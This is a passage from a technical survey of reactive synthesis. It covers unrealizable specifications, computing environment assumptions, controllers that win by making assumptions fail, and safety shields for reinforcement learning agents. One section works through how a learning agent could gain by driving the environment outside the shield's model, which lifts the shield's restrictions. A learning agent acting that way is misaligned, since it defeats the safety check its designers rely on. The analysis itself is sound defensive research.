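Mistakes in the AMBA specification showed up quickly, because either the test failed or the controller behaved absurdly, but their causes were harder to find. A failed test provides a starting point, because the environment has a counter-strategy from every state outside the winning region. A counter-strategy is a way for the environment to obey its assumptions and still make the system break a guarantee. In the printer game without an assumption, the counter-strategy is to keep the printer busy for ever.

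Maoz and Shalom, in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, use a three-floor version of the lift that must also visit every floor infinitely often. The environment can win by never pressing a button. The lift starts on floor 1 and may go up only if some button is lit, so it never leaves floor 1.

Most counter-strategies are harder to read than this one. Kuvent, Maoz and Ringert (2017) note that they often contain thousands of states, and propose a much smaller symbolic representation. Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem (2009), in *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies*, make them smaller in several ways, first by simplifying the specification. An engineer can also explore a counter-strategy by playing against it, choosing the system's outputs while the tool chooses inputs that lead to a violation. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification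 Debugging and Analysis*, consider this laborious when there are many variables, and suggest running automatic checks first.

An engineer can find which guarantees conflict by looking for an unrealizable core, a set of guarantees that no controller can meet together but that becomes realizable if any one is removed. A simple way to find a core is to remove each guarantee in turn and repeat the test. If the specification is still unrealizable, the guarantee stays out; otherwise it goes back in. This works because adding guarantees can never make an unrealizable specification realizable.

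Maoz and Shalom's lift has six cores:

- Two combine the starting floor, the rule against going up without a call, and the duty to visit either floor 2 or floor 3.
- Three combine the rule against going up without a call with the duty to visit two different floors. Once the lift is on the lower of the two, the environment stops pressing buttons.
- One combines the rule against going up without a call, the limit of one floor per step, the duty to answer calls from floor 1 and the duty to visit floor 3. The environment calls the lift to floor 1. The lift can climb to floor 2 while the button is still lit, but then the button goes out and it can't continue to floor 3.

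All six cores contain the rule against going up without a call, so an engineer who wants to make the specification realizable by changing only one guarantee must change that one. A tool that stops at the first core would not reveal this. Multiple cores are common. Among 40 unrealizable specifications that students had written for Lego robots, Maoz and Shalom found more than one core in 28, and at least 100 cores in four of them.

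Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem's *Debugging Unrealizable Specifications with Model-Based Diagnosis* presents a related method for identifying the properties and signals that may make a specification unrealizable. The method also helps when a specification is realizable but forbids something the designer wants, because it can turn that problem into one of unrealizability.

The lift's designers could drop the rule against going up without a call, but the lift would then travel up and down an empty building all night. They could instead require only that an idle lift return to floor 1, as the version in the previous section does. Or they could keep every guarantee and assume that people press a button infinitely often, which makes the specification realizable because the lift can use each press to climb. This assumption fails if the building closes or the buttons lose power for good.

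### Computing a missing assumption

Software can also propose the missing assumption. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) uses a small example to show how many candidates there may be. A system has inputs req and cancel and output grant. It must answer every request with a grant at some later step, but it may not grant in the step after a cancel or another grant. The environment wins by sending cancel at every step. Unlike in the GR(1) game, the system here chooses its output before it sees the input of the same step.

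| Candidate assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| G ¬cancel | Sufficient, but the controller can then ignore cancel altogether. |
| GF ¬cancel | Sufficient, but it restricts the environment even when there are no requests. |
| G(req → F ¬cancel) | Not sufficient. |
| G(req → XF ¬cancel) | Sufficient. Cancel must go off at some step after each request. |
| G(req → XF(¬cancel ∨ grant)) | Sufficient and weaker, since cancel may stay on once a grant has come. |

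The third candidate fails because it allows cancel to be off only at the moment of the request. Suppose a request comes at step 0 with cancel off. If the system does not grant at step 1, the environment turns cancel on from step 1, and the request is never answered. If the system does grant at step 1, the environment sends a second request at step 1, again with cancel off, and turns cancel on from step 2. The system can't grant at step 2 because it has just granted, and it can't grant later because of cancel. The second request is never answered, even though the environment has satisfied the assumption.

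Chatterjee and colleagues require an assumption to be sufficient and to be satisfiable by the environment whatever the system does. The second condition excludes the formula "false", which makes every specification realizable by permitting no environment. It also excludes assumptions about the system's outputs that the system could break. Ideally the assumption would also be the weakest sufficient one, but a single weakest assumption may not exist. For some specifications, it is sufficient to assume that a first input will eventually come, or to assume that a second will, but not to assume only that at least one of them will, because the system has to prepare for each differently.

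Georgescu and colleagues found a similar case in GR(1). Assuming either G(a ∨ b) or GF a makes their example realizable, and neither assumption implies the other. GR(1) cannot express that at least one of them holds. The strongest GR(1) assumption they found that is weaker than both, GF(a ∨ b), leaves the example unrealizable, so someone has to choose between G(a ∨ b) and GF a.

Chatterjee and colleagues compute an assumption in two stages on the game graph. The first stage produces a safety assumption. They find all states from which the system and environment could satisfy the specification by cooperating, then forbid every environment move that leaves this set. Among the safety assumptions that forbid no harmless move, this is the unique smallest one sufficient for the safety part of the specification. Computing it takes polynomial time.

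The second stage adds a liveness assumption, which marks some of the environment's remaining moves as fair. If the game infinitely often visits a state with a fair move, the environment must make that move infinitely often. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of fair moves is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Their proof encodes a standard hard problem, the satisfiability of logical formulas, as a game.

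They settle for a set of fair moves from which no single move can be dropped. Their procedure starts by marking every environment move as fair, then goes through the moves one at a time and removes each mark the assumption can do without. To test whether the remaining assumption is sufficient, it replaces the environment's choice at each state that has fair moves with a random draw that includes those moves. If the game returns to such a state infinitely often, every fair move from that state occurs infinitely often with probability 1. In the printer game, the first stage forbids nothing, because the two sides could cooperate from every state. The second stage keeps one fair move, from Busy to a free printer. Assuming that this move is fair is equivalent to GF ¬b, the assumption added by hand above.

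Some systems may need assumptions that fair moves cannot express. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) describes a game in which the environment may make a certain move any finite number of times but must eventually stop. Its method has a separate template for such limits. It avoids the NP-hard search because it does not look for the smallest number of moves.

Other tools add assumptions directly to the written specification. Many repeatedly compute a counter-strategy, add an assumption that rules it out, and test again. This can produce many assumptions, and Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) give a version that ends with a minimal set. Maoz, Ringert and Shalom (2019) developed two algorithms for GR(1) that handle whole sets of states at once. One uses the compact counter-strategies of Kuvent and colleagues and can produce many different repairs, but sometimes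 misses one that exists. The other works directly from the specification and always finds a repair if there is one, but offers only one. For full temporal logic, Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues (2021) built AuRUS, which searches for realizable specifications that resemble the original in wording and behaviour.

### Whether the assumption is true

All these methods use only the specification, not information about the environment itself, so they can establish that a controller would exist if the assumption held, but not that the assumption does hold. For example, given the mine pump's two guarantees, the first stage of Chatterjee and colleagues' method would add the assumption that high water and methane never occur together, because if they did, nothing the environment did afterwards would let the system meet both guarantees. This is the pump's second assumption, and the method would produce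 it even for a mine where floods and gas leaks often coincide. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* adopts the assumption for simplicity.

If high water and methane can coincide, the engineers have to decide which guarantee should give way. They might change the first one to

G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump),

so that the pump stays off whenever there is methane, even if the mine floods. The specification is then realizable without any assumption. The opposite change, which keeps the pump running in methane if the water is high, is just as small and also works. Nothing in the formulas shows that an explosion is worse than a flood. Ehlers and Raman conclude that people should usually make corrections by hand, because a correction has to capture what the designer intends, while software can help with the analysis.

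How much trust an assumption deserves also depends on what the environment consists of. In their paper on handling assumptions, Bloem and colleagues say that a synthesized component is correct by construction and that a component built by people deserves reasonable faith, but that assumptions about physical processes and human operators call for scepticism. In the AMBA study, ARM's standard forbids a slave to block the bus forever, so the corresponding assumption is a rule that other hardware designers are supposed to follow. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest using computed assumptions in the same way, to design interfaces and generate tests for components that do not exist yet. For a physical environment, engineers need measurements or expert knowledge instead, and some systems revise their assumptions during operation, as a later section describes.

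The opposite check looks for assumptions that the specification does not need, by removing each one in turn and repeating the test. *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability* extends this to find a minimal sufficient set of assumptions, so that the controller works in more environments. But Ehlers and Raman point out that a superfluous assumption may indicate a badly written guarantee. For example, a tool would delete the unused assumption that pumping lowers the water, but an engineer who wanted a dry mine would keep it and add a guarantee against flooding.

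## Ruling out controllers that make their own assumptions fail

As the example with x and y showed, a controller can satisfy an implication by forcing the environment to break an assumption. In their paper on handling assumptions, Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises a team's owners that the team will win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

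### Requests and grants

Their main example has one input, r (a request), and one output, g (a grant):

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The specification assumes that the environment sends requests forever (GF r) and sends no new request until the previous one has been granted. The guarantee is that a grant comes one step after every request. A controller that grants at every step meets this specification, but so does one that never grants. If the environment waits for a grant after its first request, the requests stop and GF r is false. If it sends another request, it breaks the second assumption. Some assumption therefore fails on every trace, so the implication from assumptions to guarantee always holds.

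The strict reading excludes this controller because "grant next" is a step rule. Suppose the first request comes at step 3. The environment has broken no step rule by step 4, so the system loses the game if it doesn't grant then. This holds even if GF r fails, because GF r is a recurrence assumption.

If the guarantee is weakened to G(r → F g), a grant need only come eventually. The controller that never grants then breaks no step rule, because at every step it could still grant later. Its failure, like the environment's, appears only in the infinite trace. For infinite traces, the strict formula requires only that the assumed recurrence conditions imply the guaranteed ones, and this implication is true because GF r is false, so the useless controller wins again.

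This happens because the algorithm in the previous section lets the system stay in states where a recurrence assumption is false. That was harmless in the printer game because the system could not influence whether the printer was busy. Here, however, the system can keep the game in states without requests by withholding grants.

A controller can also exploit step rules, because in the GR(1) games of Bloem and colleagues the system wins if it reaches a state where the environment has no legal next input. For example, suppose the environment must send a request one step after every grant but must not send one right after an alarm. If the controller grants and sounds the alarm in the same step, the environment cannot follow both rules, and the controller no longer has to meet its guarantees. A later section discusses whether a learning agent behind a shield can exploit such gaps.

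### Four aims for a controller

Bloem and colleagues propose four aims for a synthesized system. The plain implication meets only the first.

| Aim | What it asks of the system | Why the plain implication does or doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Be correct | Meet the guarantees if the environment meets the assumptions. | Met. This is what the implication says. |
| Don't be lazy | Meet the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when assumptions fail. | Not met. Once an assumption fails, any behaviour is acceptable. |
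| Never give up | If no controller can meet the guarantees against every behaviour, meet them when the actual behaviour allows it. | Not met. Synthesis only reports that the specification is unrealizable. |
| Cooperate | Allow or help the environment to meet the assumptions. | Not met. The system may force a failure. |

A system violates "don't be lazy" when it neglects guarantees that it could still enforce, such as serving planes after the 101st has arrived. A later section deals with assumption failures like this one, which the system did not cause. A system violates "never give up" when it neglects guarantees that it can meet only if the environment behaves favourably. An example is the specification GF(o ∧ X i), with output o and input i. The environment can keep i false for ever, so no controller can be sure of success. A controller that never sets o to true will always fail, but one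 that keeps setting it to true will succeed in many environments.

For "cooperate", the paper ranks the four possible outcomes from best to worst: assumptions and guarantees both hold, only the guarantees hold, only the assumptions hold, and both fail. Under the plain implication, even the worst outcome counts as a success. Bloem and colleagues found in 2014 that none of the existing approaches met all four aims. The remedies below mainly address the fourth aim.

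### Assumptions the environment can always keep

One remedy is to change the specification rather than the synthesis algorithm. *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2010) describes a factory in which a robot arm carries two types of product between an oven, a drill and a press. Each type needs the tools in a different order, and the drill and press may not run at the same time. The arm must complete products of both types infinitely often. This is impossible if raw products stop arriving, so the designers assumed that every product appears on the input tray infinitely often.

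To stay finite, the model also let each finished product return as a raw one, so the environment could refill the input tray only after the arm had emptied it and finished the work. A robot that did nothing would break the assumption and so satisfy the specification.

D'Ippolito and colleagues define two standards that such a robot fails:

- A best-effort controller may make the assumptions unattainable after some sequence of events only if no other correct controller could have kept them attainable after the same sequence.
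- An assumption-preserving controller never makes the assumptions unattainable where the environment could otherwise have met them within the system's safety rules.

The second standard is stricter. In one of the paper's examples, a controller sometimes enters a branch where the system can no longer reach its goals. Every correct controller has to suppress the assumption inside that branch, so this controller still counts as best-effort. But it is not assumption-preserving, because it could have avoided the branch.

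They then give a test, called assumption compatibility, that the designer can run before synthesis. It replaces the system's recurrence guarantees with "false" and checks whether a controller exists from each state of the environment model. Such a controller could succeed only by making an assumption fail. If none exists from any state, the assumptions are compatible with the environment, and every controller that solves the original problem is assumption-preserving. The test uses the ordinary GR(1) algorithm and has the same complexity. *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis*, the documentation for the synthesis tool MTSA, lists it as a single command. In *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) make a similar point about games in general: the problem disappears if the environment has a strategy that enforces its own specification.

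The factory's specification fails the test. D'Ippolito and colleagues suggest assuming instead that each product placed on the output tray eventually comes back to the input tray. Staying idle then no longer makes the assumption fail, because the environment doesn't have to return anything until the robot has delivered a product. The designer also has to assume a first delivery of raw products, because otherwise the environment could withhold them all. The same repair works for requests and grants. If the designer assumes that a first request comes and that every grant is eventually followed by another request, a controller that never grants violates the specification after one request.

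Bloem and colleagues consider compatibility a rather strong condition. It requires that the environment can satisfy its assumptions whatever the system does. Two robots in a narrow corridor can't meet this condition, since each can block the other. The test would reject a specification for them even if there is a controller that avoids blocking the other robot.

### Environmentally-friendly synthesis

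Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, keep the specification and restrict the controller. Their example is a maze of two rows and three columns, containing a robot and a moving obstacle, which is a second robot. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robots can change rows only in the middle column. The first robot must visit the upper left and lower right cells infinitely often. The assumption is that the obstacle visits the lower left and upper right cells infinitely often.

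A considerate robot waits for the obstacle to move to the upper row, follows it into the middle column, waits for it to reach the upper right cell, and then goes to the upper left. It returns the same way. The GR(1) tool slugs produced a different controller. Once the obstacle has moved up, the robot drives to the lower left cell and stays there forever. The obstacle can never return to that cell, so the assumption about the obstacle fails. The robot does not visit either of its goals infinitely often, but it still meets its specification, even under the strict reading.

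Majumdar and colleagues therefore add a requirement called non-conflictingness. At every point of every play that the controller permits, the environment must still be able to continue in a way that meets all its recurrence assumptions. The parked robot violates this requirement because no such continuation exists once it parks.

No temporal logic formula of the kind used so far can express non-conflictingness. Such a formula is true or false of each trace separately, so if every trace in a set satisfies it, every trace in a subset does too. But non-conflictingness can hold for a set of traces in which the obstacle can always choose to go to its goal, and fail when the only trace left is one in which the obstacle happens to stand still forever. Non-conflictingness depends on choices the environment had but did not use, which a single trace does not record. The designer therefore can't add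 it to the specification as another guarantee, and the algorithm has to enforce it.

#### The algorithm and its cost

The standard algorithm nests three fixed points, which the previous section called Repeat, Reach and Wait. The new one adds a fourth inside them, here called Path, and changes the rule for waiting:

| | Condition for waiting in a state |
|---|---|
| Standard | ¬Jᵉᵢ ∧ Cpre(Wait) |
| Environmentally friendly | ¬Jᵉᵢ ∧ CondPre(Path, Wait ∧ ¬Jᵉᵢ) |

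A state belongs to CondPre(P, Q) if some move leads from it into P and the system can ensure that the next state is in P or Q. In these games the environment's move and the system's reply are separate steps. Path is a least fixed point that starts from the states where the system can force progress and grows backwards along possible moves. The system may therefore wait only where a route to progress remains open. The environment may delay taking that route, but not forever if it meets its assumption.

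The standard algorithm may add a state from which the system can force progress in the same pass as a state from which the system can only trap the environment. The two kinds of state are indistinguishable in the resulting sets, so no choice among the stored moves reliably avoids the trap. The new algorithm leaves the second kind out of the winning region.

The algorithm needs an extra step when the system can keep visiting all its goals for ever while the environment never reaches its own. Majumdar and colleagues test for this by deleting the states that satisfy one assumption and checking whether the system's goals can still recur. If they can, the algorithm adds that assumption to the system's guarantees, so that the controller works towards it.

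The bound on symbolic steps stays at O(mnN²), because the best known method takes quadratic time for both three and four nested fixed points. But an algorithm that handles states one by one gets slower in theory. In the experiments, the new method was usually slower and produced much larger controllers.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Environmentally-friendly algorithm |
|---|---|---|
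| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

All the standard controllers in this table block the obstacle by parking the robot, which takes fewer states than travelling. For a fairer comparison, Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, so that no controller could block it. In the 3 × 20 maze, the standard controller then had 3,926 states and the new one 6,000, with times of 37 and 163 seconds. In the 63 × 2 maze, the new controller was still about three times as large as the standard one.

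Non-conflictingness guarantees only that the environment has some way to continue, and the real environment may be unable to use it. In an example from Majumdar and colleagues, an obstacle has to return to the lower left cell to recharge before it can go to the upper right. By then, the robot with the non-conflicting controller has moved into the middle column and is waiting for the obstacle to go to the upper right, so both wait for ever. The obstacle is "maximally flexible" in the model, and the specification does not include its need to recharge.

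### Assume-guarantee synthesis

If the environment is itself a component that someone will build, a tool can synthesize both sides together. The method comes from Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis* (2007). Given two processes with specifications Φ₁ and Φ₂, it looks for implementations that meet three conditions:

- The first process, running with any partner, satisfies Φ₂ → Φ₁.
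- The second process, running with any partner, satisfies Φ₁ → Φ₂.
- The two implementations together satisfy Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂.

The first two conditions alone would still let each process make the other fail. The third prevents this for the pair of processes that the tool builds.

Chatterjee and Henzinger test the idea on mutual exclusion, a classic problem in which two processes share a resource but must never use it at the same time, and a process that requests it must eventually get it. Each process can raise a flag to request the resource, and both can read and write a variable called turn. The tool must choose the condition under which each process waits.

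Full cooperation allows a poor solution in which each process hands the turn to the other and waits to get it back. This works while both keep requesting the resource, but if the second process requests it only once, the first eventually waits forever. Full competition gives no solution, because an arbitrary partner could use the resource while the first process is using it. Under the three conditions above, the algorithm produces Peterson's protocol, a well-known solution. Each process raises its flag, gives the turn to the other, and waits only while the other has both its flag up and the turn, so it can proceed immediately if the other no longer wants the resource.

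The computation treats the processes as players in a game. Each player's first objective is to satisfy its own specification, and its second is to make the other player's specification fail. A solution is a pair of strategies that satisfies both specifications and ensures that if one player deviates and makes the other's specification fail, the other can make the deviating player's specification fail too. Game theorists call this a secure equilibrium.

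Assume-guarantee synthesis can reject specifications that a particular pair of processes could meet. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, the first process must send a signal infinitely often but never twice in a row, and the second must copy each signal one step later. This has a solution because the second process can watch the first. If the second process must also never be silent for two steps in a row, synthesis fails. A pair that signals at every other step would satisfy everything, but a different first process could signal at every third step, which meets its own specification and makes the second process break a rule. This strictness lets engineers replace one process later without redesigning the other, as long as the replacement meets its own specification when run with the process they kept. But the method does not ensure that the kept process will allow every replacement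 to meet its specification.

### Refinements since 2015

Brenguier and colleagues object that assume-guarantee synthesis requires both sides to settle on the same solution. Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and the second sees which side the first has chosen. A pair that always keeps left is a solution, and so is a pair that always keeps right, but a car from one pair will collide with a car from the other. They instead consider only admissible strategies. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds in every case where the other does and in at least one more, and a strategy is admissible if no other dominates it. Each component needs an admissible strategy that wins against every admissible strategy of the others. For the second car, copying the first one's choice dominates always keeping left or always keeping right, so only copying qualifies. Any first car from one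 solution then works with any second car from another.

This assumes that the environment plays sensibly. Majumdar and colleagues regard that as a stronger assumption than theirs, which is only that the environment meets its recurrence assumptions unless the system prevents it.

*Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games* (2024) returns to secure equilibria with several system components and an environment. It computes a specification for each component. If every component's strategy satisfies its specification, the environment can still meet its assumptions.

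Other recent work develops strategies that "never give up". In robotics, *Admissibility Over Winning* (2024) replaces winning strategies with admissible ones, comparing what each strategy achieves against a helpful environment and against a hostile one. Admissible strategies can rely too much on the environment's help, so *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) proposes strategies that are both admissible and winning. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) likewise ranks one strategy above another if it reaches the goal against a strictly larger set of environment strategies.

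The original problem persists in newer kinds of specification. *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints* (2024) studies rules such as "at least k times in any l turns". If the environment must also obey such rules, the system may win only by making the environment break them. The paper leaves this problem for future work.

### When the environment is hostile

The usual definition of synthesis has not changed. In 2026 Georgescu and colleagues still define a winning strategy as one that satisfies the specification against every behaviour the assumptions allow. Brenguier and colleagues, who propose an alternative, acknowledge that treating the environment as an enemy is simple and sound.

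Making an assumption fail is also sometimes the right thing to do. Bloem and colleagues accept that a controller that never grants may be what the designer intended if the environment is purely adversarial. Suppose r marks an intruder's attempt to log in, and the system must raise an alert after each attempt. The assumption GF r describes a threat that the designer has to prepare for. A controller that permanently cuts off the intruder's connection makes the assumption fail, which is acceptable here. Non-conflictingness would instead require the controller to leave the intruder a way to try again.

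In the version of Majumdar and colleagues, a cooperative controller still satisfies the ordinary implication against every environment, so a hostile environment can't use the openings it is given to break the specification. But the controller is larger, takes longer to compute, and can't meet specifications that require blocking the environment. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on whether the designer wants the assumption to come true. One specification can assume both that other delivery robots keep reaching their stations and that an intruder keeps trying the door. In GR(1) both assumptions have the form GF J, so their form doesn't show which one the designer wants to come true.

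## Building a shield and attaching it to a learning agent

Synthesis normally produces a complete controller, so the specification has to cover everything the controller should do. A shield needs a much shorter specification that covers only what must never happen, because another program, such as a reinforcement learning agent, decides everything else.

### Earlier safety filters

Control engineers already divided the work this way in the Simplex architecture, which they originally used to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a complex controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simple controller for dangerous situations, and a monitor that selects which controller runs. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the simple controller is a fixed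 roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). In the traditional design, the monitor never switches back to the complex controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to switch back and to retrain the complex controller, which in this case is a neural network.

Simplex requires someone to design a backup controller. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) instead computed the filter, which they called a shield, from a temporal logic specification. They wanted to attach it to hardware designs too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic light controller for a highway and a farm road, with three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes directly from one road to the other. The shield must correct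 a bad output in the same step because it can't stop or delay the lights.

The shield should also change the design's output as little as possible, since the design may have useful behaviour that the three rules do not mention. Suppose the farm road has green and the design outputs green for both roads. The shield can turn the highway red or turn both roads red, but it cannot determine which output was intended, and the answer affects what the rules allow next. The shield of Bloem and colleagues tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. It may deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps. If a second violation occurs during that time, it enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its changes.

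A shield can enforce the traffic light rules without any assumption about the environment, because it can set the lights correctly whatever the inputs are. The water tank requires an assumption, because whether it is safe to open the valve depends on how fast the water will flow. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore gave the shield a model of the environment when they adapted the idea to learning agents.

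### From specification to permitted actions

To build a shield, a program first translates the guarantee, which must be a safety property, into a safety automaton. This finite machine reads the environment's label and the agent's action at each step, and moves to an error state as soon as the trace violates the guarantee. For the tank, the automaton needs six states besides the error state to record whether the valve is open or closed and for how long (one second, two, or at least three). Its labels distinguish only three water levels (below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99).

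The assumption becomes a second automaton, called the abstraction. It reads labels and actions too, but its error state means the environment has done something the designer ruled out. The tank's abstraction has 100 ordinary states, one for each litre. With the valve open, the level may stay the same (1 litre in, 1 out) or rise by up to 2 litres per second (2 in, none out). With the valve closed, it may stay the same or fall by up to 1 litre per second. Any other change leads to the error state.

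An automaton is an abstraction of a Markov decision process only if no trace of the process, under any sequence of actions, reaches the automaton's error state. The abstraction must therefore allow everything the process can do, though it may also allow behaviour that never occurs. It contains no probabilities or rewards and can ignore anything that does not affect safety, such as the tank's heater, so it can be finite even when the process has infinitely many states.

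The two automata then run side by side as a game. A state of the game is a pair, with one state from each automaton. In each step, the environment picks a label and the system picks an action. With Q for the states of the safety automaton, F for those other than its error state, and Qₘ and Fₘ for the same sets in the abstraction, the safe states of the game are

(F × Qₘ) ∪ (Q × (Qₘ \ Fₘ)).

A game state is safe if the guarantee has not been violated or the environment has left the abstraction. This is the implication from assumption to guarantee, since "A implies G" means "not A, or G". Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the states outside the abstraction into a single "paradise state", from which the system always wins. They do this because the system only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. As under the strict reading of GR(1) specifications, the system loses if the guarantee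 fails while the environment still matches the abstraction, even if the environment leaves it later.

The winning region comes from a single greatest fixed point,

ν S. (Safe ∩ Cpre(S)).

Here Cpre is the controllable predecessor from the GR(1) algorithm. No further fixed points are needed because there are no recurrence conditions to meet. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues note in their 2024 review, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that the computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph.

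The shield can then read the permitted actions directly from the winning region W. If the game is in state g, the environment shows label l, and δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows action a, the shield permits

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

### The water tank

The tank's game has 602 states, made up of 6 × 100 pairs, one error state and the paradise state. Most are winning. The permitted actions depend on the water level and on how long the valve has kept its setting.

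| Valve | Opening it, or keeping it open | Closing it, or keeping it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for at least three seconds | Permitted up to 93 litres | Permitted from 2 litres |
| Open for at least three seconds | Permitted up to 97 litres | Permitted from 4 litres |
| Opened less than three seconds ago | Required | Not permitted |
| Closed less than three seconds ago | Not permitted | Required |

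The specification requires a level above 0 and below 100 litres, but with the automaton's labels the level must stay between 1 and 99. The limits of 93 and 4 come from the first section, where changing the valve commits the agent for three seconds. The limits of 97 and 2 follow in the same way from a one-second commitment.

Suppose the inflow can actually reach 3 litres per second. The agent opens the valve at 93 litres, as the shield permits. If nobody draws water and the valve stays open for three seconds, the level reaches 93 + 9 = 102 and the tank overflows. The shield has still worked as designed. After the first second the level is 96, above the maximum of 95 that the abstraction allows, so the game enters the paradise state, in which the shield permits every action. The agent can then close the valve at once, which would prevent the overflow, or leave it open indefinitely.

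The abstraction can also fail too late for anyone to react. Suppose somebody draws 1 litre per second for the first two seconds. The level rises from 93 to 95 and then to 97, as the abstraction allows. If the tap then closes, the level jumps to 100 in the third second. The assumption and the guarantee fail in the same step, and the game counts as won.

Other designs check separately whether the model still fits the real system. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a 2018 design by Fulton and Platzer with one monitor for the agent's actions and another that compares the real system with the model. A later section discusses what to do when such a monitor raises an alarm.

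### Correctness and minimal interference

The proof that a shield works is by induction. If the specification is realizable, the game starts in the winning region. From each state in this region, and for every label the environment can produce, at least one action leads back into the region. The shield can therefore always permit an action, and every action it permits keeps the game in the region. No state in the region has a broken guarantee and an intact abstraction, so the guarantee can fail only if the abstraction has failed, either earlier or in the same step.

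The argument doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so the guarantee holds from the first step of training, when the agent's choices are close to random, and even for a neural network that nobody can interpret. The guarantee does require the labels to be correct. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system recognizes the object in front of it.

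Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. If the shield blocks action a after some history, the environment can force a violation after a in finitely many steps without leaving the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second Markov decision process that fits the same abstraction and history, but in which every continuation the abstraction allows has positive probability. In that process, action a leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. The designer knows only the abstraction and can't rule out that this is the real process. Any shield that is safe for all processes covered by the abstraction must therefore block a.

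The shield is minimal for the abstraction but not for the actual tank. If the inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, the agent could safely open the valve at 94 litres, since the level would reach 98.5 at most. The shield blocks this because the abstraction allows an inflow of 2 litres per second. A more precise abstraction would permit more actions but would be wrong in more environments.

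### Whether an agent can gain by leaving the abstraction

The previous section described controllers that met their specifications by making an assumption fail. A correct abstraction rules this out, because by definition no sequence of actions can make the process leave it. Alshiekh and colleagues also remove states from which the environment has no legal move, so the agent can't win by trapping the environment there.

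If the abstraction is wrong, a learning agent may have a reason to leave it. The following argument is an inference from the construction, not an experimental result. Let V be the agent's expected return while the shield restricts it, and U its expected return once the game is in the paradise state and every action is permitted. U already includes any penalties for accidents. Suppose some permitted action brings c less immediate reward than the best alternative, but takes the environment outside the abstraction with probability p. Otherwise the agent carries on as before. Trying this action changes the expected return by

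γp(U − V) − c,

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains if this is positive. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.02 and U − V = 5, for example, the attempt is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 0.099.

This could happen with the tank. Suppose the heater uses least energy at exactly 60 litres, so the agent would do best by adjusting the valve every second, which the three-second rule forbids. Suppose also that the inflow rises to 3 litres per second whenever a neighbour's pump is running, and that the agent can detect the pump. Opening the valve while the pump is running and nobody is drawing water takes the level outside the abstraction and ends the shield's restrictions. The agent could learn to do this by ordinary trial and error, without knowing that there is a shield, because opening the valve while the pump runs leads to higher returns.

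The incentive disappears if the agent's actions do not affect whether the abstraction fails, or if U is no greater than V. A designer could also end each training episode, with no further reward, as soon as the abstraction fails. This works if the agent's expected return is normally positive. If most rewards are negative, for example because each step carries a small penalty, the agent would have an incentive to end the episode early by making the abstraction fail.

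### Before or after the agent

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, and the agent picks one of them. The agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the unsafe actions removed. The learning algorithm must handle a list that changes at every step. Koenighofer and colleagues note that popular algorithms such as deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization (PPO) have versions that can, but that a preemptive shield is hard to integrate with algorithms that lack such a version.

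A post-posed shield, or post-shield, acts after the agent has chosen an action. It passes safe actions on to the environment and replaces unsafe ones. The shield works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

In the basic construction, the shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary but fixed safe action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists some alternatives: a standard action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action the agent values most. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions. The shield carries out the first safe action in the ranking and chooses one itself only if all of them are unsafe.

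When the actions are numbers, such as a motor's thrust, the shield can also choose the safe action closest to the one proposed. This changes the agent's choice as little as possible in a single step, but Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that it often puts the system at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises a similar problem with minimal interference in general. A shield that waits until the agent is about to do something unsafe may then have to force it into safe but poor behaviour.

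### Crediting a corrected action

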